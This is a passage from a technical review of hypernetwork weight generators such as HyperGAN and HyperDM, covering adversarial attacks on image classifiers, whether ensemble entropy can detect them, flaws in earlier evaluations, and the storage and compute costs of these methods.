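Suppose the right answer is 1, and an image makes 60% of the networks output −1 while the rest output 1. The average prediction is −0.2, so its squared error is 1.44. The variance of the predictions is 0.96, which brings the average squared loss to 2.4. If the image fooled every network, the loss would be 4 and the variance zero. Yao and colleagues count variance in the attacker's favour because it adds to the loss, but variance is also the disagreement that should let HyperGAN detect the attack.

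In Yao and colleagues' tests, the variance was only about a tenth of the loss, so most of the damage came from networks being wrong together. On MNIST, the variance rose during the first few steps of the attack and later fell, while the loss kept increasing. A longer attack could therefore do more harm and leave less disagreement among the networks. They measured the score of the right class, not entropy, but the variance rose and fell much as the entropy does in the majority-vote table as more networks are fooled.

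### Tests of the earlier hypernetworks

Both of the earlier methods faced FGSM attacks, but the attackers used different numbers of sampled networks.

| Method tested | Networks used for the attack | Same attack on rival sampling methods? | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperGAN | 5 to 1,000 | No, one network | Entropy |
| Bayesian hypernetwork | 1 or 32 | Yes | Accuracy, several uncertainty scores, AUC |
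| Bayes by Hypernet | 100 | Yes | Accuracy and entropy |

Krueger and colleagues first altered images using the gradient from a single sampled network. As the alterations grew, accuracy fell and uncertainty rose. Mutual information rose strongly for the Bayesian hypernetwork but not for Monte Carlo dropout. One version of the hypernetwork consistently detected adversarial examples and classification errors better than dropout, although dropout did better on most of the unfamiliar images.

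When Krueger and colleagues averaged the gradient over 32 sampled networks, accuracy fell further for the same size of change to the image, as the theory of transfer predicts, but the examples became easier to detect with the more informative uncertainty scores. Both can happen because a stronger attack can raise entropy. In the two-class example, entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.69 nats as the share of fooled networks grows from 20% to 50%, and starts to fall only when the attack fools more than half of them. Krueger and colleagues also mention two earlier studies in which uncertainty rose and then fell as the change to the image grew.

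Pawlowski and colleagues averaged the attack over 100 sampled networks and tested it on the first 1,000 MNIST test digits. They left deep ensembles out of this test. Bayes by Hypernet lost accuracy more slowly than the other methods, and its entropy rose as its accuracy fell. Bayes by Backprop had the highest entropy but lost accuracy fastest. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, Bayes by Hypernet was again the most robust overall, though dropout did better against small changes and much worse against large ones.

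The pattern isn't specific to hypernetworks. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, attacked four other kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including Bayes by Backprop and Monte Carlo dropout. They used FGSM on the averaged prediction, whose gradient is a weighted average of the individual networks' loss gradients:

$$\frac{\sum_n p_n \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_n}{\sum_n p_n}$$

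Here $p_n$ is the probability that network $n$ gives to the right class. If one network gives that class 90% and another gives it 10%, the first gets nine times the weight of the second. So the attack concentrates on the networks it has not yet fooled, which are the ones HyperGAN's warning depends on.

Accuracy still fell rapidly with small adversarial changes to the input, while predictive entropy, mutual information and disagreement over the label all rose. Random noise raised uncertainty similarly but reduced accuracy much more slowly. Rawat and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks could help detect adversarial examples even though they don't resist them. Their attack, like those on the earlier hypernetworks, takes a single step to raise the loss and isn't designed to keep uncertainty low.

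## Does the signal survive an attacker who knows about the sampling?

Suppose a classifier averages the predictions of sampled networks and rejects any image whose entropy is above a threshold $\tau$. To get past it, an attacker needs an altered image $x'$ that stays close to the original and meets two conditions:

$$\arg\max_k \bar p_k(x') \neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(\bar p(x')) \leq \tau$$

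An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to produce a wrong answer with entropy low enough to avoid the warning. This is harder than producing only a wrong answer, which was the aim of the attacks described so far. In the two-class majority vote, fooling 60% of the networks usually makes the answer wrong, but the attacker must fool about 95% to bring the entropy down to 0.20 nats.

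### What the attacker knows

An attacker who knows only one sampled network may exploit weaknesses that the other networks don't share. Ratzlaff and Li limited their attacker to one sampled network in HyperGAN's transfer test and in their attacks on other sampling methods.

An attacker who knows a fixed ensemble can look for weaknesses that all its members share. HyperGAN's strongest reported test attacked up to 1,000 networks in this way, then used a fresh ensemble to score the result.

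An attacker who has the generator can draw new networks just as the defender can, with one forward pass per network. If the attacker also knows about the entropy test, they can use new networks throughout the attack to check whether the image would trigger a warning. Ratzlaff and Li rely on the defender's ability to draw new networks, and they describe no attack that also aimed at low entropy.

An attacker with a sample of 1,000 networks comes close to knowing the generator, but Ratzlaff and Li's attack stopped once the image fooled the whole ensemble. If every network gives the wrong class a probability of 55% and the right class 45% at that point, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the attacker could continue until the wrong class had 99%, the entropy would fall to 0.06 nats.

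### Attacks on samples from the posterior

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the model and the ability to sample from it. The attack used ten sampled networks at each step, and predictions used 100. They tested four sampling methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space variational inference (FSVI), which fits a distribution over the functions that networks compute as well as their weights.

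The attacker had three tasks: to make the averaged prediction wrong, to make it wrong with low entropy so that a detector would miss the adversarial example, and to lower the entropy of unfamiliar images so that they would pass as familiar. The unfamiliar images were FashionMNIST clothing for the MNIST classifier, MNIST digits for the FashionMNIST classifier, and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

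For the two detection tasks, half the test images were ordinary and half were adversarial or unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues rejected the images with the highest entropy, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Rejecting images at random scores about 50%. They give 12.5% as the worst possible score, which treats accuracy as falling in a straight line. The exact value, for a detector that rejects all the ordinary images first, is

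$$\int_0^{1/2} \frac{1/2 - r}{1 - r}\,dr = \frac{1 - \ln 2}{2} \approx 15.3\%$$

where $r$ is the fraction rejected. By the same calculation, the best possible score is 84.7%, not 87.5%, if the classifier gets every ordinary image right and every other image wrong.

The table gives results for small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and for ResNet-18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10.

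| Dataset and method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Detection score, adversarial examples | Detection score, unfamiliar images, unaltered | Detection score, unfamiliar images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
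| MNIST, FSVI | 99.3% | 0.6% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 92.3% | 6.7% | 41.3% | 77.6% | 45.1% |
| FashionMNIST, FSVI | 92.6% | 5.5% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 94.1% | 4.2% | 19.7% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop | 94.8% | 5.3% | 19.9% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 93.5% | 5.2% | 20.1% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

Sampling did not protect the networks' predictions. Under the same attack, an ordinary single network kept 1.1% accuracy on MNIST and 8.0% on FashionMNIST, slightly more than the sampled networks.

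On CIFAR-10, after the attack on unfamiliar images, every method's detector would have rejected nearly all the real CIFAR-10 photographs before it rejected an altered house number. This matters for HyperGAN's main use because an attacker can defeat the warning by altering either a familiar image or an unfamiliar one.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's accuracy collapsed like the other methods', but it scored 60.2% for detecting adversarial digits, so its entropy still gave some warning. This result doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' statement that all the methods came close to the minimum. On FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse than random rejection. Feng and colleagues could run it only on a network of about 100,000 weights, with 10,000 training images for MNIST, so its behaviour on larger networks is unknown.

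On CIFAR-10, a many-step attack that aimed only to cause wrong answers, without trying to evade the entropy test, still cut the detection score to between 20% and 23%. With one-step FGSM, the score stayed between 77% and 85%. The earlier tests of hypernetworks used FGSM, so the rise in entropy they found is weak evidence that entropy also rises under stronger attacks.

The permitted changes were large, at 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10. With smaller changes, accuracy under attack depended heavily on the random seed and training settings, but sampled networks still had no clear advantage over single ones.

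### Why earlier tests looked better

Several earlier papers reported that Bayesian networks resist or detect attacks. Feng and colleagues checked the published code for four of these papers and found errors that weakened the attacks or distorted the scores.

They all had the same error. Attack software usually takes logits as input and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network's averaged output already consists of probabilities. Applying softmax again flattens them, so the attack works from distorted values. In a ten-class problem, a predicted probability of 100% becomes $e/(e+9)$, or about 23%.

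Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that mutual information helped to detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs, but their code contained errors. It processed ordinary, adversarial and noisy images in separate batches while the network was still adjusting to each batch, which could reveal the type of image. It also made the noisy images look nearly alike. With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information did no better than total entropy.

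Carbone and co-authors, and later Bortolussi and co-authors, had reported 97% accuracy on MNIST for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo under PGD. In the new test, accuracy was 2.2%. In the earlier tests, the networks' logits were so large that many gradients were rounded to zero, which left the attack with no direction to follow.

The same problem could affect HyperGAN's tests. Ratzlaff and Li sum the logits of all the networks in an ensemble. If the right class leads by 10 in each of 100 networks, it leads by 1,000 in the sum. In single-precision arithmetic, $e^{-1000}$ rounds to zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. If their attack used the summed logits directly, this could help explain why they found it hard to fool large ensembles with small changes. They don't report the size of the gradients, so we can't tell whether this happened.

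A 2021 defence by Zhang and co-authors looked stronger than it was, partly because the attack used one randomly chosen network instead of the averaged prediction. Correcting this lowered the defence's accuracy under FGSM from 44% to 24% at a perturbation size of 0.16.

### Does the result apply to weight generators?

Feng and colleagues did not test HyperGAN or any other hypernetwork, and they caution that their findings may not apply to other methods of approximating the posterior.

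The attack on accuracy probably does carry over, because it needs only sampled networks and their gradients, and HyperGAN provides both with little computation. The networks also aren't trained to resist altered images. Ratzlaff and Li wanted to avoid adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, because it takes a lot of computation.

It is harder to predict whether the entropy would still work as a warning. Uncertainty estimates from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo remained more useful than those from cruder methods, so the choice of sampler makes some difference. A generator whose networks disagree more than posterior samples do might do better still. But HyperGAN's small gain from averaging on CIFAR-10 suggests that its networks differ less than separately trained ones. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 attack by Zeng and co-authors that defeated uncertainty estimates on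 unfamiliar data even for deep ensembles, whose networks are trained separately.

One reasonable objection is that few real attackers would have the generator. Feng and colleagues leave open how well an attack would work without access to the posterior. The objection supports the narrower claim that the entropy warns of attackers who don't know the sampler, provided the generator stays secret.

### Training networks to differ

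If random variety isn't enough, one could train the networks to differ. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, encourage networks to agree on the right class but divide the remaining probability differently. They treat each network's probabilities for the wrong classes as a vector, scale it to length 1, and measure the volume that the vectors span. For two networks, the squared volume is $1 - \cos^2$ of the angle between them. It is 0 if both networks divide probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if no wrong class gets probability from both. Training for a larger volume should make it harder to find an adversarial example that pushes both networks towards the same wrong answer.

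Pang and colleagues' loss also rewards entropy in the averaged prediction, because without that reward the volume term has no effect on the ideal solution. This is a problem for a detector based on entropy, because training pushes familiar images towards high entropy too. With their settings for three networks and ten classes, their formula puts the ideal probability of the right class at about 59%, which means an entropy of 1.58 nats on ordinary training images, though real networks may not reach that ideal. For detection, they used the spanned volume as their score.

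The defence raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 6.6% to 30.4% under a ten-step PGD attack with a change of 0.02. The attacker knew all three networks. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) reports that a later study used more steps and found the defence less robust than previously thought, and that attacks in another study supported this finding.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, object to the settings of a 2020 re-test by Tramèr and co-authors. It began from a change of 0.15, while Pang and colleagues' adversarial training had used changes of at most 0.05. That starting point alone cut accuracy to 0.1%, so the rest of the attack had little left to do. Bui and colleagues ran milder tests on versions that combined variety with adversarial training:

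| Training on CIFAR-10 | Networks | Unaltered images | PGD, 250 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 83.9% | 41.4% | 16.1% |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 86.1% | 43.8% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial training with Pang and colleagues' method | 3 | 86.2% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Bui and colleagues' method | 3 | 84.9% | 48.6% | 20.8% |

The difference between the three-network rows is what variety adds. Pang and colleagues' method added 1.3 points under PGD and nothing under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. But the AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 test images, so they are uncertain by about a point. On a smaller type of network, the same method added 2.6 points under AutoAttack, and Bui and colleagues' method added 6.4. So variety can help networks that already have adversarial training, but the gain is modest and depends on the network and the attack.

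Bui and colleagues' method includes adversarial training for each network in the ensemble. When an attack on one network also fools a second, the second is trained to give an uncertain prediction instead of a confident wrong one. In a test with two networks, each correctly classified about 42% of the examples made to fool it and about 58% of those made to fool the other. With Pang and colleagues' method, the figures were about 32% and 62%. Attacks transferred less between Pang and colleagues' networks, but their ensemble was less accurate under attack, at 42.9% compared with 45.5% for Bui and colleagues' ensemble.

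From this, Bui and colleagues propose that an ensemble can't be secure against an attacker who knows it unless its members resist direct attack. They call this a hypothesis, and exceptions are logically possible. If three networks each had weaknesses but no altered image fooled two of them at once, the majority would always be right. HyperGAN relies on a weaker version of this condition, but its networks share enough weaknesses for one image to fool more than half of them.

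Another version of Bui and colleagues' method uses entropy to detect attacks. Its AUC was 93.4% even when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The attacks were standard ones that aimed only at a wrong answer, so this result, like HyperGAN's, doesn't show whether the method would detect an attacker who also tried to keep entropy low.

Adversarial training might also suit a weight generator, but it could make the generated networks less varied. Doan and co-authors, cited by Feng and colleagues, observed that direct adversarial training of a Bayesian network may collapse its posterior onto one mode. HyperGAN could be especially prone to this collapse because it has no term that keeps the weights themselves apart.

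### What a sound test would include

A test of a weight generator should let the attacker draw new networks at every step and attack their averaged prediction, then score the result on networks the attacker has not used. The test should increase the number of networks per step until adding more no longer helps the attacker. Separate attacks should try to cause wrong answers with low entropy and to lower the entropy on unfamiliar images.

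An evaluation should report the share of adversarial images that get past the detector, not their average entropy. Suppose two generators both average 0.35 nats on adversarial images. The first gives every image 0.35, while the second gives half of them 0.69 and the other half 0.01. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, the detector flags every attack when it uses the first generator but misses half when it uses the second. The threshold should be set on ordinary images, for example so that 5% of them are falsely flagged.

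When an attack fails, researchers must rule out a fault in the attack. Feng and colleagues recommend watching for vanishing gradients, checking for a softmax applied twice, and increasing the permitted change to the input until the model fails. They also suggest attacking a few sampled networks with their weights held fixed. If the model resists only while its weights keep changing, the changing weights may be masking the gradients.

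Attacks that don't use gradients are another check. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences of various kinds against attackers who couldn't see the weights. The strongest of these attackers had the training data, used the defence to label it, and trained a substitute network on those labels. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks like the Boundary Attack, which was used to test HyperGAN, because even slight randomness can make such attacks fail. If HyperGAN draws new networks for each query, its success against the Boundary Attack could reflect the attack's weakness.

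The comparison should include a deep ensemble and an adversarially trained network, and every method in it should face an equally informed attacker. Feng and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only approach whose measured robustness has held up at the usual attack strengths, so a generator that can't match that robustness is of little use as a defence.

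## What does a weight generator cost, and where is the idea used now?

A generator that doesn't resist attacks could still be useful if it produced an ensemble with fewer resources than training the networks separately. Ratzlaff and Li present HyperGAN as a way to "quickly create very large and diverse ensembles". Drawing another network from a trained generator is quick, but the generator takes far more storage than an ensemble of the usual size.

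### The storage sum

HyperGAN's generators output all 31,520 weights of a digit classifier. Each output is a weighted sum of the 512 units in a generator's last hidden layer, with its own 512 weights. The output layers therefore contain 512 × 31,520 = 16,138,240 weights, as many as 512 digit classifiers. The mixer and the rest of the generators add at most about 10%.

For a target network with $W$ weights, a generator with $h$ units in its last hidden layer stores at least $hW$ weights. An ensemble of $N$ separate networks stores $NW$. The generator can save storage only if

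$$N > h$$

The number of saved networks that would take as much storage as the generator doesn't depend on the size of the target network. With $h = 512$, saving the 100 networks of HyperGAN's usual ensemble would take a fifth of the generator's storage, and saving a deep ensemble of five would take 1%. Ratzlaff and Li exceeded the break-even number only in their adversarial tests, where they used up to 1,000 networks.

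HyperGAN generated networks with fewer than 60,000 weights each, and training it took less than 1.5 GB of memory for MNIST and 4 GB for CIFAR-10. Ratzlaff and Li call this surprisingly scalable, but the same design would need 239 million output weights to generate the ResNet-32 that Deutsch and colleagues generated, and 512 billion for a network with a billion weights.

### The cost of one more network

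Sampling a digit classifier from the generator takes at least 16 million multiplications, nearly all of them in the generator's output layers. The classifier needs about 2.1 million to label one digit, so sampling it takes about as much computation as labelling eight digits. Ratzlaff and Li trained each network in their standard ensembles for 100 passes through the 60,000 training digits, which takes more than 12 trillion multiplications per network.

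Running the sampled networks takes no less computation than running a deep ensemble, because every sampled network still has to process every image. If the defender draws new networks for each image to make attacks harder, each network requires 18 million multiplications per image instead of 2.1 million.

The generator also has to be trained first. Pawlowski and colleagues measured running times for their MNIST experiments with Bayes by Hypernet and its rivals:

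| Method | Time | Multiple of a single network |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 710 s | 1.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1,224 s | 1.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 2,721 s | 3.8 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2,892 s | 4.1 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | 11,504 s | 16.2 |
| Multiplicative Normalizing Flows | 21,811 s | 30.7 |

Training Bayes by Hypernet took as long as training 16 ordinary networks one after another, so on this task the generator saves time only for ensembles of more than 16 networks. Pawlowski and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of computation needed to generate the weights, compared with the little computation the target network does with them. They expect the method to scale better to deeper networks. That is plausible for convolutional networks, because the generator produces each weight only once and the network uses it at many positions in an image.

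Keeping the generated networks different from one another takes extra computation. At each training step, GPVI draws two batches of noise and trains a second network to approximate the inverse derivative in its update. Ratzlaff and colleagues also tried a standard iterative solver in place of that network. With the solver, GPVI failed to reach the right distribution even in a simple linear regression, because the noise changed at every step before the solver could converge.

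### Smaller generators

The simplest way to make a weight generator smaller is to have it generate fewer numbers. Krueger and colleagues' generator produces only a scaling factor for each unit, and all the sampled networks share the remaining weights. HyperGAN's digit classifier has a total of 74 filters and output units, so a generator with 512 hidden units would need 37,888 output weights to scale them. Adding the 31,520 shared weights brings the total to a little more than twice the number of weights in the classifier. But Pawlowski and colleagues object that generating only scaling factors limits the relations between weights that the generator can represent.

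A generator can instead produce a layer in slices, reusing its output layer for each slice. The second layer of HyperGAN's digit classifier has 32 filters of 800 weights each. Generating one filter at a time would cut the generator's output layer from 13.1 million weights to 409,600.

Pawlowski and colleagues tested slices on MNIST. The entropies below are averages, as a share of the maximum, calculated from their reported areas.

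| Design | Time | Error on test digits | Entropy on digits | Entropy on letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator per layer, whole layer at once | 11,361 s | 0.73% | 2% | 46% |
| One generator per layer, in slices | 7,119 s | 1.7% | 7% | 45% |
| One generator for the whole network, in slices | 2,961 s | 1.1% | 11% | 52% |

The fastest design took about as long as the deep ensemble but made more than twice as many errors. Its entropy rose on the letters but rose more on ordinary digits, so the gap between the two narrowed from 44 points to 41.

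### HyperDM against a deep ensemble

The strongest case that training a weight generator takes little compute comes from a larger target network. In *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024) generate the weights of a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Their system, HyperDM, turns eight random numbers into a complete set of weights. It samples several networks this way, and each produces many images from the same measurement. The variance within each network's images represents uncertainty from chance, and the variance between the networks' average images represents uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

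Chan and colleagues tested HyperDM on reconstructing chest CT scans from incomplete data and on forecasting surface temperature six hours ahead. They compared it with an ensemble of ten separately trained diffusion models and with a single diffusion model with dropout. PSNR and SSIM measure how closely an image matches the correct one, and higher scores are better.

| | HyperDM | Ensemble of ten | Dropout |
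|---|---|---|---|
| Training time, CT | 48.5 min | 441.1 min | 47.0 min |
| Time for 1,000 predictions, CT | 3.18 min | 3.31 min | 3.70 min |
| PSNR, CT | 35.16 | 34.95 | 30.25 |
| SSIM, CT | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| PSNR, weather | 33.15 | 32.83 | 31.34 |
| SSIM, weather | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

HyperDM matched the ensemble's image quality in a ninth of the training time. One member of the ensemble took about 44 minutes to train, so generating the weights added only about 10% to the training time of a single network, whereas Bayes by Hypernet took 16 times as long as a single network. This is probably because a diffusion model does far more computation with each weight than a small digit classifier does. HyperDM and the ensemble took about the same time to make predictions, as expected. The storage problem also remains, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator grows with the size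 of the network it generates weights for.

There is less evidence on uncertainty. Chan and colleagues inserted metal implants into a CT scan and a hot spot into a temperature map, then compared the methods' uncertainty maps by eye. HyperDM and the ensemble both highlighted the implants, and HyperDM isolated the hot spot better. The hot spot stood out more when they drew 16 networks instead of two or four, and a generator can supply the additional networks with little extra computation. But two altered images are too few to show how often either method would raise a false alarm.

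HyperDM's generated weights may also partly collapse, because its objective, like HyperGAN's classification loss, rewards only accuracy. Chan and colleagues say the weights don't collapse because many different settings give plausible predictions, but the existence of those settings doesn't ensure that the generator produces a variety of them.

In a test of HyperDM on a noisy sine curve, disagreement between the networks fell as the training set grew from 100 to 800 examples, as it should. With 100 examples, however, the networks' average predictions differed by a standard deviation of only 0.014, while HyperDM's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was 0.23. CRPS measures the error of a whole predicted distribution and can't exceed the average distance between the predictions and the truth. The predictions were therefore off by at least 0.23 on average, and the networks apparently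 shared most of that error. A Bayesian network trained on the same 100 examples had a similar CRPS of 0.20, but its predictions had a standard deviation of 0.30. With more data, HyperDM was clearly more accurate than the Bayesian network.

### Weights that depend on the input

In *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, Haq (2026) changes what the generator receives. A small network for each layer reads either the input or the previous layer's output, and produces the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for every weight in that layer. The FDN then draws each weight from its Gaussian. Haq wants the weights to vary more when the input is unfamiliar. As in Bayes by Hypernet, a penalty for distance from the prior keeps the weights from becoming constant. But training covers only familiar inputs, so how much the weights vary on unfamiliar ones depends on how the small networks extrapolate.

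An ensemble drawn from an FDN also can't be reused for other inputs, because each input needs new weights. Haq estimates the extra training time at two to four times that of an ordinary network.

The comparison with a deep ensemble of ten used three artificial curves and three sets of engineering data. Haq gave every method about 1,000 parameters, counting those of any generator. Each ensemble member trained for only a tenth of the usual time to equalize the number of updates, which put the ensemble at a disadvantage. The table shows the FDN version that reads the previous layer's output. AURC is the average error of the predictions that remain as one discards the most uncertain first. The other measure is the rise in CRPS outside the training range. Lower is better for both.

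| Task | AURC, ensemble | AURC, FDN | Rise in CRPS, ensemble | Rise in CRPS, FDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 3.1 | 468.5 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Sine | 1.5 | 382.9 | −0.2 | 6.5 |
| Quadratic | 56.4 | 308.6 | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| Aerofoil noise | 0.6 | 9.3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Power plant output | 0.14 | 2.84 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Building heating | 0.1 | 14.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ensemble had the lower AURC on all six tasks and the smaller rise in CRPS on four. Haq puts more weight on a different result, that an FDN's variance often rises in step with its error. But Haq measures error as the average squared distance between the $K$ sampled predictions $y^{(k)}$ and the true value $y$, which already includes the variance:

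$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big(y^{(k)} - y\big)^2 = (\hat\mu - y)^2 + \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average prediction. If that average is exactly right and the variance is 100, the error is also 100, and the method looks perfectly calibrated. On the aerofoil data, the FDN's variance rose by 28.5 outside the training range and its error rose by 28.8, so nearly all of the added error came from the variance. The same definition probably inflates the FDN's AURC, which makes CRPS the fairer comparison. The ensemble still has the better CRPS, but by a smaller margin.

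### Generating part of a network

Two other recent systems save storage by generating only some of the weights, but neither paper compares its method with a deep ensemble.

Yen, Jones and Patel (2025), in *GenUQ*, model physical systems that can respond differently to the same input, such as a piece of porous steel that might break at any of several weak points. Their generator produces a small, random subset of a network's weights, and ordinary training sets the others. It learns from the energy score, which in its simplest form is

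$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v - v \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v - \hat v' \rVert$$

where $v$ is the observed output and $\hat v$ and $\hat v'$ are predictions from two sampled networks. (The paper prints the terms with opposite signs, which would reward predictions for being far from the data.) The second term rewards disagreement. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a generator that always predicts 0.5 has an average score of 0.5. One that predicts 0 half the time and 1 half the time scores 0.25, which is better. The energy score therefore prevents the collapse that HyperGAN's objective allows.

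But GenUQ rewards disagreement only when it matches the randomness in the data. Yen and colleagues say that GenUQ has limited capacity to measure uncertainty due to a lack of data, so its results don't test whether sampled networks disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

In the first experiment, the network had 16,131 weights, and generating about 16 of them (0.1%) was enough to reproduce the system's behaviour well. The distance between the predicted and true distributions was 0.002 in the best case, compared with 0.027 for the best of five other methods. Generating 6.4% of the weights made training fail in three of four settings, and generating 25.6% made it fail every time. The system's randomness came from a single number, which may be why so few generated weights were enough.

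GenUQ's headline result for steel is that it found the point of failure 93.4% of the time, counting the best of 256 predictions, chosen by comparison with the right answer. With one prediction, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a single conventional network.

Jagtap, Sadashivaiah and Festag (2026), in *Hyper-V2X*, apply the idea to connected cars that share what their cameras capture and combine it into a map of nearby vehicles. The large part of the network that processes the images is trained in the usual way. The generator takes a summary of the shared features as input and outputs a mean and a variance for each weight in the decoder, the part that draws the map. Each prediction uses ten sampled decoders.

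| Method | Overlap with true vehicle areas | Calibration error | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-V2X | 61.4% | 0.0140 | 0.162 | 0.505 |
| Dropout at 10% | 60.4% | 0.0168 | 0.142 | 0.463 |
| Dropout at 50% | 59.4% | 0.0173 | 0.146 | 0.471 |

Lower is better in the last three columns. Jagtap and colleagues claim an advantage on all three, but in their own results dropout has the better Brier score and log-likelihood, except at 70%, the highest dropout rate they tried. When they gave the generator random noise instead of the camera features, as in HyperGAN, the overlap fell to 58.4%, below the original network's 60.4% without a generator. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from adapting the decoder to the scene.

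Their labels can also mislead. They call the entropy of the averaged prediction "aleatoric", although it includes disagreement between the sampled decoders.

### Learning from saved networks

All these generators learn from the task itself. Adversarial Posterior Distillation belongs to a different family, which the 2026 survey by Han and colleagues also covers. These methods use saved networks as training data and learn to produce similar ones, so they need a collection of trained networks first.

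A generator of this kind can fit its training data perfectly by reproducing the saved networks. A thousand samples would then be no more varied than the saved networks, and averaging those networks directly would be simpler. Han and colleagues rate these methods higher for diversity, but that may only reflect variety in the collections of saved networks. Checking whether a generated network is new would require comparing its predictions with those of the most similar saved network.

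The statistics that Ratzlaff and Li report for Adversarial Posterior Distillation don't include that comparison, but they give some reason for doubt. Across its sampled digit classifiers, the standard deviation of each layer's length is about 8% of the mean in all three layers. The percentages would match if the samples were copies of one network multiplied by different overall factors, and such copies would all agree on the label. Unrelated variation of the same size in each layer could also produce the match, so it is only weak evidence.

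### Large language models

There is little evidence yet on sampling weights for large language models this way. Chan and colleagues cite networks with more than a billion weights as a reason to avoid deep ensembles, but they tested HyperDM on an image network, with about 1,000 training examples per task. None of the four recent systems generates weights for a language model.

Haq suggests, but does not test, leaving a large network unchanged and generating only a small adapter, a set of extra weights that modifies the network's behaviour. One common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. A generator with 512 hidden units would need 33.6 million output weights to produce that adapter, compared with 8.6 billion for the full matrix.

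A deep ensemble of adapters also needs far less compute and storage than one of complete language models. Separately trained adapters take less space than the generator until there are more than 512 of them, and training each one takes much less compute than training a full network. A generator of adapters would therefore have to beat an ensemble of trained adapters.
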